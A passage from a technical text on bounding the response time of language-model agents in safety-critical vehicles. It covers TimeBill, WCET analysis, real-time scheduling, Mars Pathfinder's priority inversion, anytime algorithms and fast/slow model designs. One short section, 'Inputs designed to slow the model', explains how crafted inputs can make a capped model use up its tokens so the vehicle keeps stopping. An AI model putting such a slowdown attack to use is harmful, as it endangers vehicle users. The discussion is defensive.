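A language model adds a further problem because the number of steps varies as well as the time per step. *TimeBill* (Fan, Zou and Ma, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) predicts both and speeds up the model if the answer looks likely to be late.

For a prompt of x tokens, they model prefill time with the same quadratic formula as before, ax² + bx + c. The quadratic term arises because the model compares the tokens in the prompt with one another. During decoding, it compares only the newest token with the earlier ones, whose intermediate results it keeps in a store called the key-value cache. The time for each step therefore grows linearly with the number of tokens in the store:

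step time = p × (stored tokens) + q

The constants p and q come from measurements of the model on the chosen hardware. For each request, TimeBill then works as follows:

1. While the main model reads the prompt, a much smaller language model predicts the length of the answer.
2. TimeBill multiplies the prediction by a "pessimistic factor" k, normally 5, but never goes above the maximum length allowed. Call the result N.
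3. It calculates what fraction α of the prompt's stored context to discard so that N tokens will fit in the time budget T.
4. It discards that fraction and generates the answer.

The calculation in step 3 adds up the time for N − 1 decoding steps, since prefill produces the first token:

T − prefill time = (N − 1) × [p(1 − α)x + q + p(N − 2)/2]

Solving for α gives:

α = 1 − (T − prefill time) / (px(N − 1)) + q/(px) + (N − 2)/(2x)

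(The published formula has an extra p in the denominator of the last term, which must be a misprint because the units do not match.) TimeBill never discards more than 95% of the stored context, because discarding more would make the answers too poor.

Discarding context helps mainly with long prompts. Suppose each stored token adds 1 microsecond to a step (p) and the rest of the step takes 20 milliseconds (q). With 10,000 stored tokens, a step takes 30 milliseconds, and discarding 95% of them reduces that to 20.5 milliseconds. With 1,000 stored tokens, discarding 95% reduces the step only from 21 milliseconds to about 20. If the answer would still miss the deadline, TimeBill has no other way to make it faster.

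Fan and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on an NVIDIA A40 server GPU. The tasks involved long documents and had time budgets of 5 to 10 seconds. The time formulas had average errors of 1.22% for prefill and 1.69% for a decoding step. The length predictor was off by 43 tokens on average, compared with more than 105 for two earlier predictors.

TimeBill had the highest average score of the methods tested, with late answers counted as empty. It finished about as many answers on time as a version that always discarded 95% of the stored context. In tests of k from 1 to 8 with a 5-second budget, scores rose until k reached 5 because more answers finished in time, then fell because TimeBill discarded too much context.

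### Why TimeBill's "WCET" is an estimate

Fan and colleagues call the predicted time for N tokens the WCET, but it isn't an upper bound. If the predictor estimates 200 tokens and k is 5, TimeBill allows time for 1,000. That doesn't stop the model from writing 1,500, because only the maximum length limits the number of steps.

No choice of k limits the length of the next answer. Fan and colleagues note that a factor of 5 is common in hard real-time systems, but in their experiment it was the value that gave the best trade-off between late answers and poor ones. A different model or set of tasks could have a different best value.

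TimeBill includes a graph in which the estimated WCET stays above the actual time, but the maximum length in that test was 64 tokens. The predictor sorts answers into groups 16 tokens wide and reports the upper end of the group, so its smallest possible prediction is 16. Multiplying by the default k of 5 gives at least 80, which is above the maximum, so with that setting TimeBill would have used 64 tokens for every estimate. The graph therefore supports the length cap and the time formulas, but it doesn't test whether k times the prediction is a safe limit.

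Some length predictions also missed by much more than the average error. The root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors, was 78 tokens, or 1.8 times the average error. If the errors followed a bell curve, the ratio would be about 1.25. As Shi and colleagues showed, some of this error is unavoidable because the model samples its tokens at random.

The time per step is an estimate too. TimeBill fits its formulas to measured times, so some steps will take longer than predicted. Random errors in individual steps tend to cancel out over a long answer, but errors add up when a hot chip slows every step.

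A real bound for a language model looks more like Takano's, with a fixed limit on the work and a separate limit on the time for each unit of it:

WCET ≤ longest prefill + (maximum tokens − 1) × longest decoding step

Capping the prompt length limits prefill time, and capping the stored context limits the time each decoding step takes. Software can enforce both caps exactly, but the longest times under those caps still have to come from static analysis or measurement. On today's commercial GPUs, they have to be measured. Predictions like TimeBill's are still useful within such a bound, for example to decide how much context to keep.

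### How many tokens the vehicle can afford

Suppose the vehicle's model needs at most 0.12 seconds for prefill, which also produces the first token, and at most 20 milliseconds for each further token. At 10 m/s it has 1.5 seconds. That leaves 1.38 seconds for decoding, or 69 further tokens, for a total of 70. The same calculation for the other speeds gives:

| Speed | Time for deciding | Maximum tokens |
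|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5.0 s | 245 |
| 10 m/s | 1.5 s | 70 |
| 12 m/s | 0.8 s | 35 |
| 15 m/s | 0 s | 0 |

Even at 5 m/s, the vehicle has only as much time as the shortest budget in the TimeBill tests. TimeBill's length predictions are off by 43 tokens on average. At 20 milliseconds per token, that error would be about 0.86 seconds, more than half the time available at 10 m/s.

The 70-token limit is reliable only if the prefill time and the decoding time per token used to calculate it are accurate. If heat slows each decoding step to 25 milliseconds, a 70-token answer takes 1.85 seconds and arrives about 0.35 seconds late, after the vehicle has travelled another 3.5 metres. Doubling the prompt length could increase prefill time as much as fourfold, to 0.48 seconds, which would leave time for only 52 tokens.

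A token cap makes the model stop on time, but its answer may not contain a usable action. Many models write out their reasoning before they give a command, so after 70 tokens a model may have described the obstacle and compared two lanes without choosing either. A partial command can be worse than none because it may leave out a condition. If the full answer would have been "move left if the gap is at least 20 metres", the vehicle must not act on "move left". The software should treat any incomplete answer as a missed deadline.

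### Inputs designed to slow the model

Relying on average timings also means assuming that nobody is trying to slow the model down. Carefully chosen inputs can make a language model write much longer answers than usual, and an agent may process text or images that other people control, such as web pages, messages or road signs. An attacker can search for the rare prompts that take longest, much as Takano did with laser scans, and tests on ordinary prompts can miss them.

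Fixed caps on the prompt and the answer still hold in this case because they don't depend on the input's content. A length predictor doesn't give this protection, since the attacker can look for inputs that it misjudges. The attacker can't make a capped answer late, but may still be able to make it useless by getting the model to use all 70 tokens before it reaches a command. If the vehicle brakes to a stop each time this happens, the attacker can keep it from moving.

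## Checking that all the work fits on the hardware

Several tasks in a vehicle often share a processor, and the time they spend waiting for one another comes on top of their WCETs. Suppose that one processor runs these three:

- The monitor decides whether the agent keeps control or the fallback takes over. It needs up to 4 milliseconds every 20.
- Perception finds obstacles in the camera images. It needs up to 15 milliseconds every 50.
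- The local planner adjusts the path around those obstacles. It needs up to 30 milliseconds every 100.

Each task must finish before its next run is due, so its deadline equals its period. Whether all three tasks can meet their deadlines depends on how the scheduler, the part of the operating system that shares out processor time, chooses what to run next.

### Two scheduling rules and a quick test

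Under fixed-priority scheduling, each task has a permanent rank, and a higher-ranked task interrupts a lower-ranked one as soon as it is ready. Under earliest-deadline-first scheduling, the processor runs the task with the nearest deadline. Liu and Layland analysed both rules in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment* (1973), for tasks that run at regular intervals and never wait for one another. They proved that if some fixed ranking meets every deadline, so does the ranking that puts the shortest period first.

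Their quick test uses the processor's utilisation U, the share of its time that the tasks need. With C for a task's WCET and T for its period:

U = Σ C/T = 4/20 + 15/50 + 30/100 = 0.80

Earliest-deadline-first scheduling meets every deadline exactly when U is at most 1, so the three tasks pass. For m tasks with fixed priorities, shortest period first, Liu and Layland guarantee success if:

U ≤ m(2^(1/m) − 1)

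The limit is 0.83 for two tasks and 0.78 for three, and it falls towards 0.69 as the number of tasks grows. The example is just over the limit at 0.80, so this test can't determine whether any task will be late.

Earliest-deadline-first scheduling can use more of the processor, but it handles overruns badly. If a bug traps the planner in an endless loop, its deadline eventually passes and is then earlier than any new deadline, so the planner keeps the processor and the monitor never runs again. With fixed priorities, the monitor still interrupts the planner every 20 milliseconds. Fixed priorities are safer here because the monitor has to work when something else has failed.

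Liu and Layland assume that tasks run at regular intervals and that each task always takes the same time. They call these the "most important and least defensible" of their assumptions. If either varies, a designer has to assume the shortest interval and the longest run time.

### Response-time analysis

A more precise test calculates each task's worst response time. Liu and Layland showed that a task waits longest when it becomes ready at the same moment as every higher-priority task. From that moment, its response time R is its own WCET plus all the higher-priority work that arrives before it finishes:

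R = C + Σ ⌈R/T_j⌉ × C_j

The sum covers every higher-priority task j, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of runs. Because R appears on both sides, the designer starts with R = C and repeats the calculation until the answer stops changing or passes the deadline. For the planner:

1. 30 + 2 × 4 + 1 × 15 = 53
2. 30 + 3 × 4 + 2 × 15 = 72
3. 30 + 4 × 4 + 2 × 15 = 76
4. 30 + 4 × 4 + 2 × 15 = 76

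The response times are 4 milliseconds for the monitor, 19 for perception and 76 for the planner, so all three tasks meet their deadlines.

The monitor can take up to 24 milliseconds to detect a problem, even though each check takes only 4. If a plan expires just after one check, the next may not start for up to 20 milliseconds. The designer should therefore include all 24 milliseconds in the fixed delays in the hazard calculation.

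### Work that cannot be interrupted

The three tasks leave a fifth of the processor free, and the designer may want to use it for the agent's language model. Running the model at the lowest priority keeps it from delaying other tasks only if they can interrupt it at any point. The special-purpose chips that run neural networks often can't save a half-finished computation and resume it later, or can do so only with high overhead, according to *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (Blanco, Russo and colleagues, 2026). If the monitor becomes ready just after a piece of model work has started, it has to wait for that piece to finish.

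Engineers call this wait blocking. If B is the length of the longest piece that can't be interrupted, the formula becomes:

R = C + B + Σ ⌈R/T_j⌉ × C_j

The results for different lengths, in milliseconds, are:

| Task | Deadline | No model | 10 ms pieces | 16 ms pieces | 25 ms pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 20 | 4 | 14 | 20 | 29 |
| Perception | 50 | 19 | 33 | 39 | 52 |
| Local planner | 100 | 76 | 90 | 96 | over 100 |

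The longest safe piece is 16 milliseconds, because the monitor takes 4 of its 20 milliseconds to run. With 25-millisecond pieces, all three tasks can be late, even though the model has the lowest priority.

When tasks can't be interrupted, blocking can make them miss deadlines however low the utilisation, as Buttazzo, Bertogna and Yao (2013) point out in *Limited Preemptive Scheduling for Real-Time Systems*. For example, a 17-millisecond task that runs once an hour adds almost nothing to the processor's load, but if it starts just before the monitor is ready, the monitor finishes after 21 milliseconds.

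The model in the previous section would not fit on this processor. Each of its decoding steps takes up to 20 milliseconds, which is 4 milliseconds over the limit, and its 120-millisecond prefill would have to be split into at least eight pieces. Even if all its work were split into short enough pieces, the model would be guaranteed only 20 milliseconds of processor time in every 100. A 70-token answer that takes 1.5 seconds on an otherwise idle processor could therefore take 7.5 seconds here, but an agent moving at 10 m/s has only 1.5 seconds.

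### Short pieces, separate processors and reserved time

One remedy is to have the model check at fixed points whether anything more urgent is waiting. If a 20-millisecond decoding step passes through 32 similar layers, a check after each layer would limit blocking to about 0.6 milliseconds. But very short pieces can waste time, because each interruption can push the model's data out of the processor's cache, and reloading it takes time. Buttazzo and colleagues report measurements on one processor in which cache effects lengthened a task's WCET by as much as 33%. If each break takes 1 millisecond, 10-millisecond pieces waste a tenth of the model's time and 4-millisecond pieces waste a quarter. Some sets of tasks miss deadlines both when interruptions are always allowed and when they never are, but meet them all with a few well-placed breaks.

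The model can also run on its own processor, which is the only one of these remedies that gives it enough time in the example. The monitor then no longer waits for the model to finish a piece, but the WCETs must still allow for delays from shared memory.

Spreading tasks over several processors makes it harder to check that all the work fits. Blanco and colleagues give the example of three jobs that take 6 milliseconds each and must all finish within 10 milliseconds on two processors. The jobs need 18 milliseconds in total and the processors offer 20, but if no job can be interrupted or moved, one processor would have to run two of them, which takes 12 milliseconds and misses the deadline.

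The third remedy is to reserve a fixed budget of processor time for a task in every period. In the example, the designer could reserve 20 milliseconds in every 100 for the model, which is all the time the other tasks leave. A reservation also caps the task's processor time, because the scheduler stops a task that has used up its budget. Linux offers reservations through its SCHED_DEADLINE scheduling mode. A reservation doesn't remove blocking, because the scheduler can stop the model only at the end of a piece of its work.

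### The Mars Pathfinder resets

Tasks can also block one another by sharing data. NASA's Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997. A few days later, soon after it began collecting weather data, its computer started resetting itself (Jones, 1997, *Mars Rover Experience with Threads*). Reeves (1997), who led the spacecraft's software team, explains the cause in *What really happened on Mars?*

A high-priority task on Pathfinder distributed data from the instruments, and had to finish within each 125-millisecond cycle. It shared a list with the low-priority weather task, and a lock ensured that only one task used the list at a time. The resets happened in this order:

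1. The weather task took the lock.
2. Several medium-priority tasks interrupted it before it could release the lock.
3. The data task became ready, needed the lock and had to wait.
4. The medium-priority tasks kept running, so the weather task could not finish with the list.
5. The task that set up the next cycle found that the data task had not finished, and the software reset the computer.

The spacecraft kept the data it had already collected, but it lost the rest of that day's activities until the following day.

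This is called priority inversion, and it is worse than ordinary blocking because the wait depends on tasks that never use the lock. In the three-task example, suppose the planner locks a map for 2 milliseconds and the monitor needs the same map. Perception can interrupt the planner and run for 15 milliseconds while the monitor waits. The monitor then finishes after 15 + 2 + 4 = 21 milliseconds, which is too late.

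The fix was priority inheritance, in which a task holding a lock that a more urgent task needs temporarily takes on that task's priority. In the example, perception could no longer interrupt the planner while the monitor was waiting, so the monitor would finish within 6 milliseconds. Jones and Reeves (1997) trace the method to a 1990 paper by Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky.

Pathfinder's operating system had this option, but its supplier had left it off by default for that kind of lock to make the software faster. The engineers reproduced the fault in the laboratory in less than 18 hours, using a recording tool they had deliberately left in the flight software. They switched the option on. Because the setting affected every lock of that kind, they tested the change extensively before sending it to Mars.

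The engineers had seen the fault before landing but could not reproduce it. Their tests had not covered data rates as high as those on Mars, where the medium-priority tasks were busier. A response-time calculation that included the lock would not have depended on testing under the right conditions, but the engineers would have needed to know about the lock, which was inside the operating system's own code.

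### Planning with more than one WCET

A conservative WCET bound can make a workable system fail the test. Suppose that perception has never taken more than 15 milliseconds in testing, but static analysis can prove only a bound of 30. At 30 milliseconds, the three tasks need 110% of the processor, so no scheduling rule can guarantee all their deadlines.

Vestal (2007), in *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance*, proposed giving each task several WCETs, each with a different level of confidence. The levels come from aviation, where a fault in level A software could destroy the aircraft and a fault in level D software is at worst an inconvenience. The designer checks each task with the figures that match its own level. If perception is critical and the planner is not, the calculation becomes:

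- Perception must meet its deadline even if it takes 30 milliseconds. Its response time is 30 + 2 × 4 = 38, so it passes.
- The planner must meet its deadline if perception takes no more than the 15 milliseconds seen in tests. Its response time is still 76, so it passes too.

Vestal tried the method on three sets of avionics software from Honeywell. Depending on the set, every task could take 11%, 42% or 59% longer than the traditional analysis allowed before the set failed the test. The two larger gains also required running critical tasks in short slices. Vestal had to guess some figures because the engineers had not collected their timings for this purpose, and calls the results suggestive but not conclusive.

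Later researchers added a rule for when an optimistic budget proves too small, which Burns and Davis (2022), in *Mixed Criticality Systems*, credit to Baruah. The system starts with the optimistic budgets. If any task exceeds its own, the scheduler drops all low-criticality work so that the critical tasks can use their larger budgets. In the example, the scheduler would drop the planner as soon as perception ran past 15 milliseconds. The vehicle would then get no new local plans, so the fallback controller must be a critical task.

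Dropping a task completely is not always necessary. Even if perception took 30 milliseconds every time, the planner could finish within 190 milliseconds, so the vehicle could still have a new plan every 200 milliseconds.

Burns and Davis warn that a system can pass the test before and after a switch but miss a deadline during it. Suppose a high-priority but non-critical task talks to passengers and takes 10 milliseconds in every 20. A critical task that runs every 50 milliseconds has an optimistic budget of 20 milliseconds and a cautious one of 40. In normal operation, the critical task finishes after 40 milliseconds. Once the scheduler has dropped the talking task, the critical task can use its full cautious budget and still finish after 40. But if the critical task overruns its optimistic budget, the scheduler can't detect this until 40 milliseconds have passed, and the talking task has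 already used 20 of them. The critical task then needs another 20 milliseconds and finishes after 60, 10 milliseconds past its deadline.

The word "criticality" can also mislead. Graydon and Bate, in *Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*, object that researchers use it for three different things: how rigorously engineers must develop a piece of software, how important the software is, and how much confidence they have in its WCET. Some functions are dangerous if they give a wrong answer but harmless if they are late, so a designer who ranks tasks by safety level alone may keep one of these and drop a task that needed to finish on time. A larger WCET estimate isn't always more trustworthy, since it may come from a less reliable tool.

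### Allowing a few missed deadlines

Many tasks can miss an occasional deadline without harm, as long as the misses don't come close together. The weakly hard model allows at most m misses in any k consecutive runs. At 10 m/s, each missed run of the local planner leaves the vehicle on its old plan for another metre. If the designer allows one miss in any five runs, the vehicle never travels more than one extra metre without a new plan. A requirement that 80% of runs finish on time would be much weaker, because it would allow 20 consecutive misses in 100 runs, and the vehicle would travel an extra 20 metres on its old plan.

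An average would also hide the clusters of slow answers that a difficult junction can cause. In *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning*, Zhang and Mo (2026) make the same objection to scheduling methods that limit only the total number of violations, since missing the wrong deadline can make a control loop unstable. In *Mixed Criticality Systems with Weakly-Hard Constraints*, Gettings (2015) combines the two ideas as an alternative to dropping all low-criticality work after an overrun.

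The designer still has to justify m and k based on the hazard. If the vehicle can't safely follow its old plan for one more metre, m must be zero and the deadline is hard.

### Letting a learned scheduler propose

Fixed schedules based on WCETs waste time, since most runs finish early. Blanco and colleagues use a small neural network to fill the gaps without trusting it to protect hard deadlines. Before the system starts, it builds a reference schedule that contains only the hard tasks and meets all their deadlines. While it runs, the following happens every 5 milliseconds:

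1. The network proposes what each processor should do next, mixing hard tasks with other requests.
2. A simple program checks the proposal against the reference schedule.
3. If the proposal passes, the processors carry it out. Otherwise they follow the reference schedule for that stretch and discard the other requests in the proposal.

To pass the check, the proposal must run each task's steps in the required order and finish any hard task it completes by that task's deadline. By the end of the stretch, it must also have completed every hard step that the reference schedule would have completed. No step may finish so late that it delays a later one. If all this holds, the system can return to the reference schedule at the end of the stretch and still meet every hard deadline. Blanco and colleagues prove this for any proposal, however the scheduler produced it.

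In a simulation of six chips running image-recognition networks, the method finished 81.4% of extra requests on time when they arrived every 10 milliseconds on average, compared with 59.5% for the best alternative. When requests arrived every 40 milliseconds, the figures were 98.3% and 96.8%. No hard task missed its deadline. The network that makes the method's decisions took about 38 microseconds for each one, less than 1% of each 5-millisecond stretch.

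When the researchers switched off the check, the network missed 0.2% of the hard deadlines, even though it had learned to avoid such misses. At that rate, a monitor that runs 50 times a second would be late about once every ten seconds. The check prevents these misses only if the worst-case execution times (WCETs) are correct, and in these tests they came from measurements.

Zhang and Mo use a similar arrangement to share a wireless link among sensors. A learning algorithm proposes how much of the link each sensor gets, and a calculation moves the proposal to the nearest allocation that keeps all the data fresh enough. In their simulations, this method never exceeded a freshness limit, while four other methods did so in 1.65% to 64% of time slots. The guarantee applies to a simplified model of the link, and it fails if no allocation can keep all the data fresh enough. Blanco and colleagues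 avoid the second problem for hard tasks by refusing any new one that doesn't fit into the reference schedule.

### When the workload keeps changing

Robot builders object that none of this suits their machines. In *Automatic Latency Management for ROS 2*, Blass, Hamann and colleagues make this argument about ROS 2, a popular open-source framework for assembling robot software from ready-made components. The components come without WCETs, and the people who combine them often don't know how they work inside. The load also depends on the surroundings. A program that tracks moving objects has the most work to do in a crowded city, while one that works out the robot's position from landmarks has the most in empty countryside. No place produces both worst cases at once, so a designer who reserves enough time for both reserves more than the robot needs.

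Their answer is ROS-Llama, a program that measures the other software while the robot runs and adjusts the time reserved for each part. The designer only has to state goals, such as showing an obstacle on the map within 200 milliseconds of the laser measurement, and say which goals to give up first when the robot is overloaded. In tests on a small wheeled robot under load, the longest observed delays were shorter with ROS-Llama than with the standard Linux scheduler. *Real-Time Execution Management in the ROS 2 Framework* (Stark, 2023), a dissertation by the same lead researcher under a new name, adds a way to calculate response-time bounds for ROS 2 software.

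ROS-Llama works well for work that can sometimes be late. It can't support a hard deadline by itself because it relies on measured times, and the first crowded junction may take longer to process than any of those measurements.

The objection is also weaker for the tasks that most need a guarantee. Checking whether a plan has arrived, or braking along a stored path, takes about the same time on a busy street as on an empty one. A designer can reserve time for those tasks in advance and let something like ROS-Llama divide the remaining time. Perception is harder to guarantee, because the fallback may depend on it and its work grows with the number of objects in the scene. The designer can cap that work, for instance by tracking at most 50 objects, but must then decide which objects the vehicle may ignore when there are more.

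## Fitting the agent's thinking into the time allowed

A cap of 70 tokens makes the vehicle's model stop within 1.5 seconds, but the model may not have produced a usable command by then. Researchers were already working in the 1980s on the general problem of how a program can make good use of whatever time it has.

### Anytime algorithms

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) gives the example of a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. The robot first sees each object as it emerges from behind a partition, and must recognise it before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses the image, the more likely it is to be right. If the belt speeds up or two objects arrive close together, the robot has less time for each.

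They coined the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that suits such a robot. It has three properties:

- The computer can suspend and resume it at almost no cost.
- It returns some answer whenever the computer stops it.
- Its answers improve with time in a well-behaved way.

The value of the answer as a function of computing time is called the performance profile. In a profile with diminishing returns, the answer improves quickly at first and then more slowly. In a "one-shot" profile, the program has nothing to offer until it finishes. If it needs time τ and its answer is worth κ:

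value after time t = 0 if t < τ, and κ if t ≥ τ

With a deadline of 1.5 seconds, a one-shot program that needs 1.6 seconds is useless. Dean and Boddy found that one-shot programs work well when the time available hardly varies, or when the program usually needs much less time than it has. Neither condition holds for the vehicle, whose time to decide falls from 5 seconds at 5 m/s to zero at 15 m/s.

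Diminishing returns also make it easy to divide time between problems with the same deadline. The computer gives each slice of time to the problem whose answer would improve most. If another tenth of a second would raise the chance of recognising one object from 70% to 80% and another from 90% to 92%, it should work on the first. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the harder case of a system built from several anytime algorithms. In the vehicle, for example, more time for perception gives the planner a more accurate picture but leaves it less time to plan.

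Some algorithms can trade time for quality only if they know their time limit in advance. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues call these contract algorithms in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (2002), and they call algorithms that can give an answer at any moment interruptible. Zilberstein et al. write in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* that many AI techniques are contract algorithms.

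A designer can turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one by running it repeatedly with increasing time limits. Runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds finish after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. If an interruption comes just before 15 seconds, the best finished answer is from the 4-second run. When the limits double each time, the longest finished run always has more than a quarter of the total time.

The difference matters when a deadline moves. Suppose the vehicle's model starts with 1.5 seconds, and then a pedestrian steps out and leaves it only one second. If the software processes the prompt once and then runs the model with caps of 10, 20 and 40 tokens in turn, the three answers arrive after about 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 seconds. After one second, the vehicle has a 20-token answer. If the model had instead spent the time on one long answer planned for the full 1.5 seconds, that answer would be unfinished.

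### Mandatory and optional work

Real-time scheduling has a related idea called imprecise computation. *Scheduling Periodic Jobs That Allow Imprecise Results* splits each task into a mandatory part, which produces an acceptable result, and an optional part, which refines it. The mandatory part must finish by the deadline, when the scheduler discards any unfinished optional work. *Algorithms for scheduling imprecise computations* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 1991) presents this as a way to prevent timing faults and degrade gracefully, because the user gets an approximate result when the exact one would be late.

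The schedulability test then has to cover only the mandatory parts. In the previous section's example, the monitor, perception and the local planner shared a processor. With a cautious WCET of 30 milliseconds for perception, they needed 110% of it. Suppose the planner can find a path that avoids every obstacle in 10 milliseconds, and spends the other 20 making the path smoother. The mandatory work needs only 90% of the processor:

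4/20 + 30/50 + 10/100 = 0.90

Response-time analysis gives 90 milliseconds for the planner's mandatory part, so it meets its 100-millisecond deadline. When perception runs for its full 30 milliseconds, passengers get a rougher ride, but the vehicle still has a new path on time.

The optional part can also be a different program. *Imprecise computation model* (Leung, 2007) considers tasks that have a fast version and a slow one. The fast version's running time is mandatory, and the extra time the slow version needs is optional. Getting only part of the extra time is no use, so the scheduler must grant all of it or none.

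### How a language model's reasoning compares

A language model's reasoning meets the first of Dean and Boddy's conditions because software can pause the model after any token and resume it later, as long as the context stays in memory.

A model that reasons before it answers usually has no command to give until the reasoning ends, so its performance profile is close to one-shot. It is also worse than the one-shot programs that Dean and Boddy analysed. They treat the time to an answer, τ, as fixed, but the length of a model's reasoning varies at random, even for the same prompt.

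The third condition is doubtful too. Liu, Lin and Natarajan, in *Scheduling Real-Time, Periodic Jobs Using Imprecise Results*, call a process "monotone" if the accuracy of its intermediate result never falls as it runs for longer. Nothing ensures this for a language model, which can write down a correct choice and then replace it with a wrong one after more reasoning. Even if the reasoning improves steadily, the information it is based on becomes more out of date as the model runs.

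A designer can still build an anytime system around a model. The mandatory part could be a short command from a fast model or an ordinary program, and the optional part could be a longer answer that replaces the command if it arrives in time. The system's response time is bounded only if the mandatory part's response time is bounded. Researchers have tested several ways to combine quick answers with longer reasoning, and the simpler method of cutting the reasoning short.

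### Capping the reasoning

Real-Time Reasoning Gym, the test environment that Wen and colleagues built around their real-time loop, has three games. In Freeway the agent crosses lanes of traffic, in Snake it collects food that soon disappears, and in Overcooked it shares a kitchen with a partner that makes its own choices. The gym measures time in tokens, so results don't depend on the hardware. The game moves one step each time the model has generated a set number of tokens, from 32,000 down to 4,000. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best result observed in that game.

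At medium difficulty, with a cap of 4,000 tokens per move, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.01, while DeepSeek-V3, which answers without extended reasoning, averaged 0.39. R1 produced useful moves mainly when its reasoning fit within the cap. When the software cut it off, it usually produced no move.

A looser cap helped. With 8,000 tokens, R1 averaged about 0.29 and beat V3 in Overcooked by 0.66 to 0.37, but it still scored zero in Freeway. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model with a built-in setting for its reasoning budget, had an even sharper threshold in Freeway:

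| Tokens per game step | Score with a reasoning budget | Score without extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| 16,000 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| 8,000 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 4,000 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

This is close to a one-shot profile, because reasoning with fewer than some number of tokens is worse than no reasoning. Gemini also often exceeded its budget, so a setting or an instruction isn't enough to enforce a deadline, and the surrounding software has to stop the model.

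Even the tightest of these caps, 4,000 tokens, takes about three minutes to generate at the 0.047 seconds per token that Wen and colleagues measured on DeepSeek's servers. At 10 m/s, the vehicle has time for only 70 tokens. Its software could end the reasoning after 60 and make the model use the last 10 for a command. Commands would then arrive on time more often, but they would be based on unfinished reasoning.

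### Choosing a planning method that fits the deadline

Instead of interrupting a long computation, a designer can avoid starting one that won't finish. In their power-grid study, de Curtò and de Zarzà gave the agent four planning methods:

- **Predefined** planning fixes the whole plan once and follows it.
- **Sequential** planning revises the rest of the plan after each step.
- **Hierarchical** planning first divides the required cut in electricity use among the branches of the network.
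- **Search** simulates several complete schedules and keeps the one with the lowest predicted cost.

On its own, the selector chose hierarchical planning, and with a deadline of 2 or 4 seconds, nine planning events in each simulated day were late. Adding a gate, a fixed rule that replaces any method whose expected running time exceeds the deadline, eliminated the late events. The gate switched to sequential planning at 2 seconds and to a search that compared only two schedules at 4 seconds. It made no changes with deadlines of 8 or 30 seconds.

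However, the running times were assumptions, and the simulation used the same times to decide which events were late, so the gate was never wrong about whether a method would finish in time. It could be wrong on a real server, given how much the language model's answer times varied. De Curtò and de Zarzà suggest that a live gate should use the probability of finishing in time. For a hard deadline, the gate needs an upper bound on the running time.

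Their study also tested whether a gate needs to learn. Across 144 scenarios, it measured how far each gate fell short of the best method for that scenario, using a penalty score that combines overload, low voltage and unnecessary cuts. A gate that learned from the scenarios' features did no better than always using sequential planning. When it chose only among methods fast enough for the deadline, its average shortfall was 29.0. A rule with no learning had an average shortfall of 28.7. It used search if search's assumed 5.5 seconds fit the deadline, and sequential planning otherwise.

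The researchers made both of these comparisons after seeing the original result, so they are weaker evidence than a planned test. But the simple rule has another advantage, which is that an assessor can check it in a minute. For the vehicle, a similar rule might be:

| Speed | Maximum tokens | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 m/s | 245 | Reason briefly, then give a command |
| Up to 10 m/s | 70 | Compare two manoeuvres and name one |
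| Up to 12 m/s | 35 | Name a manoeuvre without reasoning |
| Above 12 m/s | None | Leave the response to the fallback |

The gate must use the highest speed the vehicle could reach before the answer takes effect. If the vehicle is accelerating from 9 m/s to 12 m/s, a 70-token answer that was allowed when the model started will be too late.

### Running a fast and a slow model together

AgileThinker, also by Wen and colleagues, runs two models in parallel. A slow model reasons about a frozen copy of the game for as long as it needs, often over several steps. Near the end of each step, a fast model reads the current state of the game and the slow model's reasoning so far, then picks a move. The fast model is prompted to treat this unfinished reasoning as advice that may be out of date. In earlier two-model designs, the fast model either worked independently or had to wait for the slow one to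 finish.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the fast model and R1 as the slow one, the average scores over the three games were:

| Condition | Fast model alone | Slow model alone | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy games, 8,000 tokens per step | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Hard games, 8,000 tokens per step | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Medium games, 32,000 tokens per step | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Medium games, 4,000 tokens per step | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

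The fast model fails when the game gets harder, and the slow model fails when the game speeds up. AgileThinker's score drops much less in both cases. Its advantage remained in a test that measured time by the clock instead of in tokens, with a game step every six minutes. In that test, AgileThinker scored 0.88 in Freeway, compared with 0.24 for the fast model and 0.12 for the slow one.

AgileThinker doesn't always outperform the fast model alone. In Snake at 4,000 tokens per step, the fast model alone scored 0.48 and AgileThinker 0.42. With a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on hard games at the same speed, the fast model alone did slightly better in Freeway and clearly better in Overcooked. When steps are that short, the slow model has probably written little of use by the time the fast one reads its output.

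The fast model also needs the right amount of time. With only 500 tokens, it couldn't use the advice. When it had far more tokens than it needed, it finished early and missed the slow model's latest reasoning. The best limit was near the length of the longest answer the fast model would naturally write, about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games.

For a machine with a hard deadline, the fast model would serve as the mandatory part. Because it is also a language model, it needs its own cap, its own WCET and a fallback for answers that don't finish. Its response time must include any time spent waiting for the slow model.

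### Learning when to plan

AgileThinker divides time between its two models in a fixed way, although some situations need more thought than others. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to choose how long to plan before each decision. Their planner uses tree search instead of a language model. Tree search simulates many possible sequences of moves, and the moves it chooses get better on average as it runs more simulations, so it is much closer to a true anytime algorithm.

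In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the method works as follows:

1. The small network looks at the game and chooses a planning time of one to four frames.
2. The search runs 32 simulations per frame. It starts from the moves that the agent will make in the meantime, so that it plans for the position in which its own move will take effect.
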